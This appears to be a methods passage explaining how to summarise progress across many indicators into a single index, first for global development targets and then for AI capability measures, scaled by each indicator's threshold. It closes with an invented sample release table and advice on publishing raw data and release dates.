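If any progress counts as improving, I is 65, U is 18 and W is 17, so D is 74, which sounds healthy even though the world is on track for only about one target in six. The five categories show this at a glance and restore some of the depth that D leaves out. If the 34 targets without an assessment were included, D for all 169 would be 59 if all 34 had gone backwards and 79 if all 34 had improved.

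AI has no agreed targets for 2030, so an author can't copy the categories exactly, but can instead divide each change by that indicator's threshold. A rise of 8 points on a test with a threshold of 4 is then a change of +2, and so is a fall of 10 accidents if the threshold is 5. These scaled changes have no units, so the author can report their median for the whole list. The median measures how clearly the indicators moved, not how much the changes matter, because a more precise test has a smaller threshold and so gives the same change a larger score.

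An invented release for an index of twelve indicators could look like this.

| Item | Published value |
| --- | --- |
| Version | List 2, fixed on 1 January |
| Improving / unchanged / worsening | 6 / 2 / 1 (67, 22 and 11 per cent) |
| D | 78 |
| Missing | 3 indicators; D for all twelve is between 58 and 83 |
| Median change | +1.8 thresholds |
| Largest rise | Repairing software, +5.0 thresholds |
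| Largest fall | Operating robots, −3.1 thresholds |
| Changed since version 1 | One threshold raised from 3 to 4 points; D would have been 83 without the change |

Readers can investigate the two largest moves. If the software test rose by five thresholds because its publisher had corrected faulty questions, someone who knows the test will probably notice.

The release should link to a file with every raw value, its source, and the date the author recorded it. The author should announce the publication date in advance and keep to it, so that nobody can delay a disappointing result.
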